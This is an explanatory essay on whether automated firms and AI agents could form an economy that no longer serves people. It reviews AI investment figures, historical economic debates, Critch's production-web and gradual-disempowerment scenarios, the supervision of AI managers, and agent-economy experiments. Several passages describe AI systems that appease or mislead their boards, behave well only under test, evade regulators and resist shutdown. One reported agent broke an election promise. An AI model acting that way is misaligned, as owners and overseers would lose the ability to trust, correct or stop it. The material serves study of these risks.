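The AI boom already involves firms buying from other firms on a very large scale. According to a Financial Times count after first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77 per cent more than the year before. Amazon has since raised its plan to about $220 billion, and Alphabet has raised its plan to about $200 billion.

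The $725 billion is still small next to what households spend. It comes to about one dollar for every $31 of American consumer spending, and some of it goes to other countries. Consumer spending also rose by almost $1.3 trillion in the year to the third quarter, before adjusting for inflation, which is about four times the planned increase in the four companies' investment. If both kept growing at their recent rates, the four companies would outspend all American households in about seven years. That is very unlikely, because lenders would stop funding them long before then.

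The boom may already be hurting households in ways other than job losses. In *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, Rainey (2026) reports that investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 per cent in the third quarter, while investment in housing fell by 3.3 per cent. He writes that data centres squeezed out home building. One quarter is limited evidence, and high interest rates also hurt house builders. Still, this is how an economy would stop serving households, with companies outbidding them for builders, land and electricity while total spending remained high.

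Some of the companies also finance their own customers. In September 2025 the chip designer Nvidia announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which planned to fill new data centres with Nvidia's chips. Two weeks later Nvidia's rival AMD agreed to let OpenAI acquire up to about a tenth of AMD's shares for almost nothing, in stages, as OpenAI bought AMD's chips. Critics compare such deals to the loans that telephone equipment makers gave their customers around 2000, many of which were never fully repaid. Defenders answer that customers want more computing than anyone can supply, and that the money pays for real equipment.

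Both can be right. Suppose a chipmaker buys $10 billion of shares in an AI company, and the AI company spends the $10 billion on chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, although its own money paid for them. The deal doesn't inflate GDP, because the chips exist and statisticians don't count share purchases as output. But the chipmaker has in effect swapped chips for shares, and the trade was a good one only if somebody outside the circle eventually pays the AI company enough. At present, those outsiders are subscribers and businesses with customers of their own. Circular deals postpone the need for people to pay, and their backers are betting that people eventually will.

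### An argument from 1905

More than a century ago, economists were debating whether firms could do without consumers. Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky, an economist from the Russian Empire, claimed that an economy could keep growing while people consumed less and less, as long as its industries grew in the right proportions. In a 1905 book, he imagined that machines had replaced every worker but one. This last worker would set all the machinery going, and it would make new machines and consumer goods for the owners. He wrote that the working class would have disappeared without disturbing the growth of capital at all.

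His arithmetic is correct. Output could rise from $100 to $120 and then $150 while consumption fell from $50 to $40 and then $30. Firms would still sell everything as long as they invested $50 in the first year, $80 in the second and $120 in the third.

Rosa Luxemburg, a Polish-German Marxist, argued in *The Accumulation of Capital* (1913) that firms would have no reason to keep such an economy going. Mines would dig more coal so that steelworks could make more steel for the builders of mining machines, and she thought it absurd that capitalists would expand production forever merely to produce more. She also argued that workers couldn't afford the extra output. She concluded that capitalism depended on buyers outside it, such as peasants and people in the colonies, and would break down once it had absorbed them all.

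The Polish economist Michał Kalecki compared Tugan-Baranovsky and Luxemburg in 1967. In his view, Tugan-Baranovsky had described something that could happen but had not explained why it would, since nothing obliges firms to invest whatever households leave unspent. Luxemburg had noticed this problem, but she was wrong to think that only outside markets could solve it. Capitalism has survived the loss of most of the outside buyers she had in mind.

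Luxemburg's capitalists need a reason to want more machines, and automation could fill that gap in a way neither she nor Tugan-Baranovsky considered. A program with a standing instruction to reinvest 80 per cent of its revenue would keep ordering machines whether or not anyone had a use for them. Tugan-Baranovsky's economy is therefore possible if programs like this control enough money. Its weak point is that somebody must first choose to give them the money.

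### Would anyone build an economy that serves nobody?

Alexander thought that loops of companies that only supply one another, like his steel and robot makers, would arise only by accident. The first companies had to sell to people, and later ones to people or to existing companies, so he reasoned that every company serves some human need, directly or through others. Nobody needs a closed loop, so he thought nobody would pay to set one up. A very rich person could afford to, but Alexander couldn't see why they would want to.

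His example of an accident is the pricing of a book about the genetics of flies. Two online sellers used pricing programs, one of which kept its price just below its rival's, while the other kept its price about 27 per cent above. Each adjustment triggered another, until the price passed $20 million. It is a good example of programs reacting to one another with no human purpose behind the result, but a poor one of an economy without customers, because nobody bought the book at that price and the programs used almost no resources. Two companies that exchanged steel for robots would need mines and furnaces, which are hard to acquire without anyone noticing.

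Besides accidents, Alexander allowed for gradual drift along very long supply chains, and for people deliberately giving an automated body preferences of its own, as with the automated charity for mathematics. He supposed that such bodies might account for 0.1 per cent of the preferences behind the economy and humans for the other 99.9. He found this reassuring because a buyer's power is limited by its share of the money.

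That share could grow from 0.1 per cent, because an automated fund could reinvest everything it earns while people spend much of their income. If the fund grew by 5 per cent a year and human wealth by 2 per cent, the fund would own half of all wealth after about 240 years. In a faster-growing economy, with the fund growing by 15 per cent and human wealth by 5 per cent, it would take about 76 years. These figures are a reason to watch such funds rather than a forecast, since any government that noticed could tax the fund long before then.

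The argument from history also explains only how companies begin. Suppliers accept orders without checking who the final customer is. The battery company started out selling to families and ended up selling batteries for trucks that haul raw materials. It needed paying customers at every stage, but nobody had to want an economy without families.

Some people reply that such an economy would collapse anyway. They argue that in the past, when part of an economy has come to serve only itself, it has failed, and people have called it a bubble. Whether an economy without human customers would fail in the same way depends on why bubbles burst. In an ordinary bubble, investors hold something because they expect to sell it for more. The bubble bursts when enough of them want their money back at once and can't find buyers. They want the money for uses outside the bubble, such as paying for retirement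 or repaying a loan.

The steel and robot makers could survive many such withdrawals, because on the figures used earlier they could give away about a fifth of their output in every round without shrinking. But a pensioner can't live on mining robots, so to pay her the companies would have to sell robots to someone who makes things she wants, or make those things themselves. Either would connect them to human customers again. If they could do neither, their shares would be worth only what the next investor would pay for them, and the reply would be correct.

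The collapse therefore depends on backers who want something from outside the loop. A bank that must repay its depositors would pull out of a loop that never paid in cash, and so would a pension fund. An automated fund with no depositors, which may never pay anything out, has no reason to withdraw and could lend to the same factories indefinitely. Most money today belongs to backers who will want it back. The technology companies have borrowed heavily to build data centres, as Reuters notes, and their lenders expect repayment in dollars on fixed dates. Because of those debts, even the circular part of the AI boom depends on customers who can pay.

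### AI systems as buyers

Citrini Research puts machines' spending on discretionary goods at "zero", but machines need many other things. Replacing a billion robots that cost $30,000 each and last five years would cost $6 trillion a year, more than a quarter of what American households spend on everything. The robots would also need electricity, spare parts and somewhere to work.

Anton Korinek, whose wage scenarios were discussed earlier, described people and AI systems in the same terms in a 2019 paper, *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*. Both absorb scarce resources and supply something to production. A person absorbs food and housing, and an AI system absorbs chips and power. In his most extreme case, an economy made up only of AI agents would produce and absorb large amounts of output with no role for people. He called the belief that economic activity needs human demand a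 fallacy.

Korinek is right about the arithmetic, but the need to replace a worn-out robot becomes demand only when somebody or something with money places an order. Today the buyer is nearly always a company with human owners, which replaces the robot if it expects to profit. To be a buyer in its own right, an AI system would need to control some money, and Korinek discusses ways it might do so both within property law and outside it. An instruction to keep itself running and an account to pay from would be enough, even if the system didn't want anything as a person does.

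If AI systems did become buyers, they might have little reason to buy from people. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models this possibility. Each trader, human or machine, spends fixed fractions of its money on its own products and on those of others. The total amount of money never changes. Each trader's only goal is to maximize its benefit per round in the very long run, which depends on how much benefit a dollar buys and how many dollars the trader still has.

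Suppose a village can make its own goods or buy better ones from a city, and the city spends all its money in the village. Each dollar the villagers spend on local goods gives the village one unit of benefit.

| Share of its money the village spends in the city | Share of all money it holds in the long run | Benefit per round if city goods are 1.5 times as good | If they are 3 times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
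| None | 100 per cent | 1 | 1 |
| Half | 67 per cent | 0.83 | 1.33 |
| All | 50 per cent | 0.75 | 1.5 |

City goods that are only 1.5 times as good as the village's own are not worth buying, because the village loses more by parting with its money than it gains in quality. The village breaks even when the city's goods are exactly twice as good. If the city spent less than all its money in the village, its goods would have to be more than twice as good for the village to break even.

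Cai and colleagues then consider two very capable AI agents and two people, and assume that a dollar always buys more from either AI agent than from either person. The AI agents therefore never buy from the people, and any money that people spend on AI products never comes back. In the long run, people do best to trade only with each other. In every equilibrium of the model, the two groups do not trade, and superintelligence brings people no benefit. If people in this position spent a tenth of their remaining money on AI services each month, they would have 28 per cent of the original sum left after a year and less than 1 per cent after four.

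The result seems to contradict comparative advantage, which implies that the weaker party always has something worth selling. Ricardo's cook can lower the price of a meal until the machine's owner prefers to buy it. In this model, however, the benefit that a dollar buys is fixed, so people can never make their goods cheap enough to interest an AI agent. The model also assumes that only the very long run counts, so a treatment that cured someone's cancer would be worthless to her if she paid for it from savings she never recovered. Finally, people in the model keep their own land and energy. They are cut off from the AI economy but don't have to bid against it for these resources, which makes their position more comfortable than it might be in practice.

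The point about money coming back holds despite all these objections. People who could no longer sell their work would have to live on dividends, rent or government payments, so their spending would influence production only as long as they could claim that income as owners or voters. A household that lost this income would soon have nothing to spend, and the battery company could keep making batteries for trucks.

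## Could people lose control of automated firms they own?

The shareholders of a fully automated battery company would have the same legal rights as shareholders have now, including the right to elect the board, replace the program that runs the company and tell the new one to make something else. Anyone who thinks that people could lose control of such companies has to explain how owners could keep these rights but be unable to use them.

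### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch offered an explanation in a 2021 post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. His story begins with software that studies a company's cash flow, communications and working relationships and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can direct their staff without them, and companies in nearly every industry use it to replace managers, sometimes even the chief executive. Companies that keep human managers take longer to agree on deals and fall behind, so they face pressure to automate too.

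The most automated companies then trade more and more with one another. Critch imagines them in materials, property, construction and utilities, along with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. They form what he calls a production web, which needs nothing from companies outside it. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all the human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages. Banks run by people take too long to move money, so the companies switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the payment records they would have used to follow what the companies were doing. Few people complain, because the companies also sell them excellent goods at very low prices, and these benefits to customers make it hard to sue the companies for harm.

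By this stage, even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. Each company aims roughly to maximise production in its own industry, but its exact aims depend on a vast number of parameters that engineers tuned in the early years for good business results. By the time people agree that the companies are working against them, the factories are too well defended and supply too many basic needs to be shut down. The companies no longer have to please anybody, and they gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people, unlike machines, need.

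Critch tells several versions of the story, all of which end in human extinction. In one, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, banks automate to keep up, and regulators demand detailed reports. Some countries relax their rules to attract the companies and grow rich, which forces stricter countries to follow. A much faster version starts with programs that broker deals for a share of the profit. Within a year they are giving away houses, cars and yachts, partly so that homeowners won't support regulation.

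Critch concludes that competition drives the outcome, whichever job or company automates first. He compares this to a group of people walking to a restaurant. Anyone can be at the front, and if one person wanders off, the others keep going and she catches up. Similarly, persuading one company to keep its human managers would achieve little if a rival then took its business. Critch thinks changing the rules for all companies may be easier, just as it can be easier to talk a whole group out of a restaurant than one member.

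The versions illustrate this claim but aren't evidence for it, since Critch wrote all the endings. In every version, he assumes that companies that give up human control grow faster than companies that keep it, and that nobody with power over all the companies intervenes in time.

Critch and David Krueger described an earlier version of this idea in a 2020 report. They imagined idealistic people setting up companies that run themselves, at first to make finance or supply chains more efficient, and later in mining, oil and forestry. If some combination of these companies could sustain and expand an economy without humans, people would have nothing to offer in trade and so no way to influence it. Nobody would have decided to launch such an economy, so nobody would be responsible for making it safe. Its pollution and resource use would endanger people unless the leading companies agreed among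 themselves to protect them. This explains how workers and suppliers could lose their influence, but owners are in a different position because they don't have to offer a company anything in return to control it.

### Companies that keep their profits

Perhaps competition would eliminate the companies that pay their owners. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, reached this conclusion by applying the logic of natural selection to firms. Salvador Pueyo is an ecologist in Barcelona. He assumes that AI systems do what their programmers intend and that governments leave markets alone. He also accepts a view common among several schools of economists, that a company's growth depends mainly on the earnings it keeps:

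retained earnings = output − wages − dividends and interest − depreciation − taxes

Companies that retain more grow faster, so they come to make up most of the economy, whether or not anyone wants this. Apart from depreciation, everything the formula subtracts is a payment to people or their governments, and Pueyo expects competition to push all these payments down. Wages would fall to what workers need to survive, or to nothing. Companies that paid dividends to households would lose out to companies that had no effective owner or were owned by other companies. He calls the role of human shareholders in such an economy "parasitic". Parasites in nature often die young and persist by reproducing very fast, which shareholders can't do. He finds some hope in the threat to shareholders, because it would give the rich as much reason as anyone to prevent such an economy.

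To see how selection works, suppose that two companies start with equal capital and both earn 20 per cent a year on it. One reinvests everything, so it grows by 20 per cent a year. The other pays some of its profit to its owners, who spend it. The table shows the second company's share of their combined capital.

| Years | If it pays out half its profit | If it pays out a twentieth |
|---|---|---|
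| 0 | 50 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 10 | 30 per cent | 48 per cent |
| 25 | 10 per cent | 45 per cent |
| 50 | 1.3 per cent | 40 per cent |

After 50 years, a company that pays out half its profit is tiny compared with the faster-growing company. Its owners still gain a lot, because their company is 117 times its original size and has paid them 116 times their original investment in dividends. If they had invested those dividends in the faster-growing company instead of spending them, they would still own half of the two companies combined. Selection therefore works against owners who consume a lot, but a company can pay dividends without reducing its owners' share of the economy if they reinvest the money.

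Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a more basic objection in his reply to Critch. The faster-growing company also has shareholders, and after 50 years of reinvesting everything, they own a company 9,100 times as large as the one they started with. A company that served them perfectly would automate all its work, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as it could, like the companies in Critch's story. Competition explains why the company reinvests its profits, but not why it would refuse to hand them over when the shareholders asked.

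Christiano also thought that people could live well without losing much ground. If savers put aside 99 per cent of their income on average and one person saved only 95 per cent, he estimated that her share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. (If wealth grows in proportion to saving, the loss is nearer a third, and she ends up almost 7,000 times richer.)

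This objection doesn't apply to Pueyo's companies without effective owners, but somebody has to give them their first capital. A company that ignores its owners creates an opportunity for investors. Capital Gains, a finance newsletter, describes a period when managers put customers and employees ahead of dividends, although shareholders still had the legal right to choose the board. Investors such as Carl Icahn and Nelson Peltz could buy large stakes in underperforming companies and use that right. An automated company that hoarded its profits would attract the same kind of investor if a new board could still change what its software did.

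### Boards that stop asking

Critch replied to Christiano by describing how a board might lose that ability. He treats alignment, or how closely an AI system's goals match what the people it serves want, as a matter of degree. In his account, a board appoints a program that serves it well, and meets with it regularly to review its decisions. These meetings slow the company down, so when rivals drop theirs, the board tells the program to act without asking, even though the program may warn that it will then make more choices the board would dislike. Every board wishes the others would stop letting their programs act without asking, but the boards fail to reach an agreement, and competition law may hinder one.

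How much this matters depends on how much the meetings slow a company's growth, which neither man estimated. In the table above, if supervision lowers a company's growth from 20 to 19 per cent a year, it still has 40 per cent of the two companies' combined capital after 50 years, and its owners might well accept that to stay in charge. If supervision halves its growth rate, it ends up with 1.3 per cent.

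Christiano was not persuaded. He thought a program that kept the board happy at every meeting while moving further from what the board wanted was clearly misaligned, since a well-aligned chief executive would tell the board where the company was heading. Another participant in the discussion asked why the programs, each of which could foresee the danger, wouldn't themselves negotiate an agreement between the companies. Carl Shulman added that the United States, its allies and China produce a large share of the world's economic output, and that they are willing to regulate companies and invade small countries for much less serious reasons than human extinction. He thought they would stop the competition if honest AI advisers told their leaders it was about to kill everyone. Critch still put the chance of a race to the bottom that ended in extinction this century at 10 per cent or more.

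Christiano and Critch disagree less than they seem to. Christiano conceded that many customers would be reasonably happy with systems like the one in Critch's story, which passes its audits and pleases the board, and that commercial pressure might therefore not produce safe systems. He thinks the remedy is better engineering. Critch expects companies to work on the engineering anyway and thinks the neglected problem is getting them to agree on limits.

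Competition and reinvestment don't take control of a company away from its owners unless something else goes wrong. The AI systems may pursue things the owners don't want, or the owners may be unable to judge or overrule the systems' decisions. A company might also have no human owners in the first place, if the law allowed it.

### Would AI managers be harder to supervise?

Owners had trouble supervising managers long before AI. Adam Smith complained in 1776 that company directors, who look after other people's money, can't be expected to watch it as anxiously as their own. Economists now call this the principal-agent problem, in which one person (the principal) relies on another (the agent) who has different aims and knows more about the job. In 1976 Michael Jensen and William Meckling divided the resulting "agency costs" into what owners spend watching managers, what managers spend proving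 they are trustworthy, and what owners lose anyway.

Small shareholders have almost no reason to monitor a company's managers. Suppose that managers are about to waste $100 million at a company worth $10 billion. A shareholder with $1,000 in the company who spent a weekend stopping them would save $10. An index fund, which holds shares in every company on a list and charges very low fees, has a similar problem. If it owned 8 per cent of the company and charged investors 0.05 per cent a year, preventing the waste would save its investors $8 million but earn the fund's manager only $4,000 a year in extra fees.

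Such funds nevertheless have a great deal of voting power. Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst estimated in 2019 that three managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, cast about a quarter of the votes at large American companies. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), big investment firms are increasingly passing votes back to the people whose money they manage. This is unlikely to put more pressure on boards, because individual shareholders overwhelmingly support management.

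An AI manager could be easier to supervise than a human one. It would not want money for itself or a family. Its owners could keep a complete record of what it did, give it the same decision a thousand times with small changes, and test it on invented emergencies before trusting it with a real one. They could also replace it overnight without severance pay. It might cost less too. Hedge fund managers become very rich by taking a cut of their clients' money, and Slate Star Codex points out that an automated fund that took no cut would have an advantage even if it chose investments no better.

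Other parts of controlling a firm would become harder. Owners control human managers partly through bonuses, the threat of dismissal and, in the worst cases, prison, but there is no reason to expect a program to respond to these unless its training happens to have had that effect. A program that can recognise a test may also behave well only during tests. The number of decisions would make bad ones hard to catch. Suppose a program makes 10,000 decisions a day, and one in a thousand serves a purpose its owners would reject. A person who can review 20 decisions a day will find a bad one about every 50 days, and by then the program will have made about 500 bad decisions.

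A second AI system could check every decision, much as outside auditors check accounts. The owners would then have to decide whether to trust the checker. If one developer had trained both systems in the same way, the second might miss serious faults in the first. Copies of one program could also make the same mistake at hundreds of companies on the same day, whereas human chief executives make different mistakes from one another.

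A program that perfectly maximized a company's share price could still act against its shareholders' interests. Another participant in the debate over Critch's post gave the example of someone who owns shares in a company that poisons the place where she lives. Her shares go up, but she is worse off. Most large investors also own shares in competing companies, so one company's success can reduce the value of their other holdings. Human managers already make these trade-offs, but a program that pursued the share price more effectively would make them more often.

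AI managers would probably be easier to supervise than human managers where owners can specify what they want and measure whether they got it, such as preventing theft or inflated expenses. They would be harder to supervise where owners have to understand a strategy before they can object to it. Owners who can't follow a strategy can still switch off the program behind it, but they will rarely want to while profits are rising.

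### Drift through long chains

Alexander worries that a long chain of companies could lose its original purpose even if every owner kept control of their company. If each of a hundred layers kept 99 per cent of what the layer below it wanted, only about 37 per cent of the original purpose would survive (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). If each layer kept 95 per cent, less than 1 per cent would survive. Critch used the same arithmetic to argue that even a system that is 99.99 per cent faithful is not aligned enough, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero.

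Errors multiply like this only if nobody corrects them. A battery company that receives impure lithium sends it back, and the mine has to supply purer lithium or lose the order. If buyers caught nine errors in ten, each layer would in effect preserve 99.9 per cent of the purpose, and about 90 per cent would survive all hundred layers. Human supply chains are already very long, and most new cars still work. The miners don't need to know about soccer practice as long as they deliver ore that the next company will pay for.

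However, buyers check whether goods work, not whether anyone ultimately needs them. A haulage company checks that its truck batteries hold their charge, but it has no reason to ask whether the cargo will ever benefit anyone. Such checks would not have prevented Alexander's floating platforms in the Atlantic, because there would have been a satisfied customer at every stage.

Chains of delegation are more worrying than supply chains. A woman's retirement savings might pass from her pension scheme to a fund manager, then to a company's board, then to the program that runs the company, and then to other programs that it instructs. If 90 per cent of her wishes were preserved at each of these five links, 59 per cent would remain at the end. Unlike the battery company, she receives no product that she can inspect and send back. She gets a yearly statement, but she can't tell from a good return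 what the company did to earn it.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extended the argument from companies to governments and culture. The title refers to humans losing influence as AI replaces people in many small steps, each sensible on its own, without any AI system seizing power. Krueger co-wrote both this paper and the 2020 report.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because institutions need people. People sometimes steer an economy deliberately, as when they go on strike or boycott a company, but most of the time they influence it without trying to. You can buy a coffee in a rich city because farmers, shippers and baristas wanted to earn a living, and you can pay for it because somebody needed your work. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence matters more than the deliberate kind,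 and that people overlook it because they have never seen an economy without it.

Competition would push companies to replace people, as in Critch's story, and the paper describes other pressures. An employer pays payroll taxes and must meet safety rules for a human worker but has few such obligations for an AI system. If students and employers expect machines to take over a skill, they stop investing in it, so human workers fall behind before the machines arrive.

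The authors distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps through shares or government payments, but make up a shrinking part of an economy that grows without them. Eventually, nearly all economic activity might serve AI operations, such as enormous computing centres performing calculations nobody understands. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. AI systems might outbid them for land and energy, or markets might stop maintaining the supply chains people need to survive.

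The authors see the same dependence in politics. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, which has helped ordinary people gain schooling and the vote. Governments that rely on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. A government funded by taxes from AI companies might be less responsive too, and it could use automated police that never refuse an order. In culture, they argue, harmful ideologies used to be limited because their followers had to survive to spread them, but AI systems could spread an ideology that destroyed its human followers.

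These changes could reinforce one another. AI companies can spend their profits on lobbying for rules that suit them and on changing public opinion. Some remedies also only move the problem. Taxing AI companies and sharing out the money protects people's incomes, but citizens then depend for their living on a government that no longer depends on them for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

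### Is misalignment doing the work?

Tom Davidson found the economic part of the paper unconvincing. He agrees that wages would disappear, but argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems did earn wages, competition might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, since anyone can make more copies. A government could also tax the wages at more than 50 per cent and give people the money. People would then also remain the main customers for culture, even if machines produced most of it.

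He had a similar reply about governments. Citizens might lose their influence, but the politicians and executives in charge would not, unless their AI systems misled them. He saw no good reason why the few dozen people who lead the most important countries and AI companies would compete so hard that they all lost power, if they had honest and extremely capable advisers. He therefore thought the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either rely on misaligned AI or end with a few people in charge. He guessed that a world in which everyone lost power despite well-aligned AI was about a tenth as likely as either of those outcomes.

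Davidson also questioned whether being disempowered is always bad. People are often selfish and incompetent, and an AI system that understood their interests might serve them better than they serve themselves. People would still direct such a system if they could take decisions back from it. Similarly, an owner who lets a good manager run her company loses control only if she tries to intervene and fails.

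Davidson then made the best case he could for the opposite view. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies whose systems have no desire for power but are never fully honest. Customers prefer systems that flatter them, and anyone who wants to compete has to use a system that diverts more than 99 per cent of the value it creates to its own ends. People adopt beliefs that excuse this, and they treat warnings as attacks. Owners who insist on honest systems keep their wealth but become a small minority. Davidson found this story more convincing than he had expected, but he doubted that such half-aligned systems would last for long. If millions of them were clever enough to run the economy, people could also set them to work on improving alignment.

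A different objection is that human control was never very good. Even in a democracy, a majority of citizens can't reliably make a company shut down a particular data centre, because the law protects the company. Any comparison between the past and an automated future should account for these limits. But a determined majority can elect a government that changes the law, and the company will eventually have to comply.

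Some defenders of the paper doubt that honest AI advisers would be enough. One asks the reader to imagine that people account for 60 per cent of all goal-directed activity in the world, and companies and states for 20 per cent each. Giving everyone a loyal AI representative could make people more effective, but companies and states would use AI too, and they might gain more from it. If AI made people twice as effective and the other two groups ten times as effective, the human share would fall from 60 per cent to 23 per cent.

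These figures are only illustrative, and the calculation treats a company as an agent separate from its owners. If the owners can still give it orders, its growing power is partly theirs. The argument therefore works only for companies whose owners have already lost control of them, and the two sides disagree about whether that would happen. It is stronger against the idea that AI advisers would protect everyone equally, because most people own very little of any company.

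### Control by a few owners

Even if Christiano's and Davidson's objections are both right, very few people might control the economy. If the shareholders of automated companies keep their power, the outcome depends on who they are and which of them have enough votes to affect decisions. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, owns a small part of Meta but controls a majority of its votes because his shares carry extra voting rights.

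Campaigners say that American law is moving further in this direction. Americans for Financial Reform's *Oligarchs Take Over Corporations* (2026) accuses Delaware, Texas and Nevada of competing to strengthen company insiders at the expense of ordinary shareholders. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) complains that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, has stopped ruling on disputes over shareholder resolutions and no longer lets investors with less than $5 million make certain appeals to other shareholders. Both sources are arguing a case, and supporters of such changes would say that they protect companies from nuisance resolutions and lawsuits. The changes are unrelated to AI, but they would determine who could give orders to an automated company. Small investors who had lost their votes could do little more than sell their shares.

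Concentrated ownership would solve some of the problems described above. Someone who owns half of a company has a strong reason to spend a weekend preventing a $100 million mistake, since doing so would save her $50 million. A small group of owners could also reach agreement more easily than thousands of boards, whether to slow down, to keep people in charge, or to ignore everybody else.

Owners would also have less time for each company if they owned more of them. A person who works 2,000 hours a year can get to know one battery company well, but if she owned a thousand automated companies, she could give each only two hours a year. She would have to rely on AI systems to tell her what the companies were doing, and on other AI systems to check whether the first ones were honest.

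## Do AI agents form an economy when left to deal with one another?

Critch's production web assumes that automated companies would keep trading after people stopped arranging the deals. Researchers can test a small part of this assumption by giving AI agents a scarce resource, letting them deal with one another and recording what happens. If the agents formed an economy, they would trade, lend, specialise and follow rules that nobody had written for them.

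The same behavior could have two other explanations. Most of these agents run on language models trained on human writing, so an agent that offers a loan may only be continuing a familiar kind of text. And an experimenter who casts some agents as buyers and others as sellers has built a market into the experiment. Account balances are better evidence than conversation, because an agent can describe a loan that never changes anyone's balance. If agents are really responding to scarcity, their behavior should also stop when the scarcity ends and persist when the wording changes. If they worked out an arrangement through experience, erasing their memories should disrupt it.

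### Six agents and a shortage of work

Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, built 24 small worlds to test whether AI agents would form an economy on their own. Each world had six identical agents, which ran either on GPT models or on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and lasted up to 25 days. An agent started with 38 units of energy. It used 3 units a day to keep going and 0.08 each time it called its model, and it stopped for good if it ran out. New energy came only from three computer security puzzles a day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units, which an automatic checker marked. Agents could send messages, give one another energy, vote and stand for office. Nobody told them to trade, share or keep promises.

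The researchers also ran one world without puzzles. Its agents exchanged 83 messages and chose leaders who picked resources for the group, but none gave energy to another. Zhang and Shang conclude that in this world, balances, voting and a means of payment were not enough to start trade without production. The evidence is limited because it comes from a single world, and because a gift of energy would not have kept any agent going. The agents stopped when they used up a separate allowance of model calls, while they still had energy.

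In the 12 main worlds, where work was available, agents made 86 transfers worth 135 units in total. Of these, 32 gave an agent enough to pay the next day's charge when it otherwise could not have. Agents in two of the 12 worlds made no transfers, although they had the same tools.

In half of the main worlds, the winner of an election decided who got the puzzles. The other half were otherwise the same, but the winner had only the title and the system handed out the puzzles at random. The remaining 12 worlds kept the winner's power to assign puzzles and changed one other thing.

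| Version of the world | Worlds | Transfers | Loans | Promises of work | Votes exchanged for work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner assigns the puzzles | 6 | 52 | 13 | 10 | 3 |
| Winner has no power | 6 | 34 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| No instruction to survive | 4 | 46 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Neutral symbols replace political words | 4 | 47 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Energy is only symbolic | 4 | 1 | 0 | 36 | 5 |

Candidates promised work only when the winner would get to hand it out. One agent promised another a puzzle in return for its support, but after winning, it gave all three puzzles to other agents. It later admitted that it had broken its promise.

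Giving the winner real power also made the agents less equal. Zhang and Shang averaged two Gini coefficients, one for the work agents had received and one for the energy they held. A Gini coefficient runs from 0 (every agent has the same) towards 1 (one agent has everything). The average was 0.085 higher where the winner assigned the puzzles, with a p-value of 0.025, which only just met the threshold the researchers had registered in advance. Nearly all of the increase came from energy, and agents that had stopped counted as holding none, so some of it may reflect which agents were still running. But where winners had this power, there were fewer days on which no agent received work, and the longest wait for a turn was shorter.

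When energy became symbolic, so that running out no longer stopped an agent, the rescues disappeared. There were 41 transfers in the four matched worlds with real energy and one in the symbolic worlds. Agents in the symbolic worlds still competed for office and made 36 promises of work, nine of which they kept. They had more time to make promises because every agent lasted the full 25 days.

This is good evidence that the rescues were a response to scarcity and not just talk. The evidence for credit is weaker. The same four matched worlds had 12 loans, all in the two that used GPT models. Only one loan appeared when the researchers removed the instruction to survive, and only one when they replaced the political words, though neither change altered what a loan was worth. GPT agents also made nearly all the transfers in the matched worlds, while DeepSeek agents made nearly all the promises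 in the symbolic ones. The kind of economy that appeared seems to have depended a good deal on which company trained the model.

None of the main worlds was close to supporting itself. Like the steel and robot companies with the worse recipe, the agents used more than they produced. The 72 agents started with 2,736 units of energy from the experimenters and earned only 944 more, so about three quarters of their energy came from that initial supply. On average, an agent lasted 11 of the 25 days. The agents could have earned enough to survive, since the three puzzles together paid 70 units a day and six agents together used about 30, but they solved only about five puzzles per world.

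### A town where money stopped moving

A larger experiment had a different problem. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, put 100 agents in a simulation of a lakeside district in Pokhara, Nepal. The agents worked shifts and bought food, and some owned businesses, where they could set prices and wages. The researchers, who work for Karela Technologies, tracked every rupee through 91 runs, most of them two simulated weeks long.

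When tourists arrived 12 times as often, the revenue of the town's businesses rose 4.6-fold. Wages rose by about 3 per cent, too little to distinguish from no change, so their share of revenue fell from 90 per cent to 20 per cent. Owners changed the price of only 0.3 per cent of the items on their menus. The researchers also gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 agents chosen at random, who still had nearly 97 per cent of it thirteen days later. Human households typically spend between 20 and 50 per cent of a windfall, although two weeks is a short time to do so.

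Hayek thought that people learn what has become scarce from changing prices. The agents in this town could set prices, but they did so only 18 times out of about 28,000 actions in a typical run. This was partly because the design gave every menu starting prices, which stayed in place unless the owner changed them.

Regmi and colleagues then erased the agents' memories and found no detectable change in any result, but replacing the language model changed everything they measured. If the agents had formed their habits by dealing with one another, erasing their memories should have changed the results. The habits seem more likely to have come from training.

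The distribution of wealth did shift in longer runs. An agent's starting rank predicted its later rank almost perfectly after two weeks and noticeably less well after 26 weeks, though only one run lasted that long. Short experiments may therefore miss some of what an agent economy would eventually do.

### Shopping and haggling for people

Other experiments give agents a human customer to serve. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, a Microsoft project, simulated a market in which 100 agents shopped for customers and 300 agents represented restaurants or building contractors. A shopping agent might have to find a restaurant with a particular dish and live music. It searched a directory, asked questions, received offers and paid. The customer gained only if the order met every requirement:

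gain = value of the order (zero if anything is missing) − price paid

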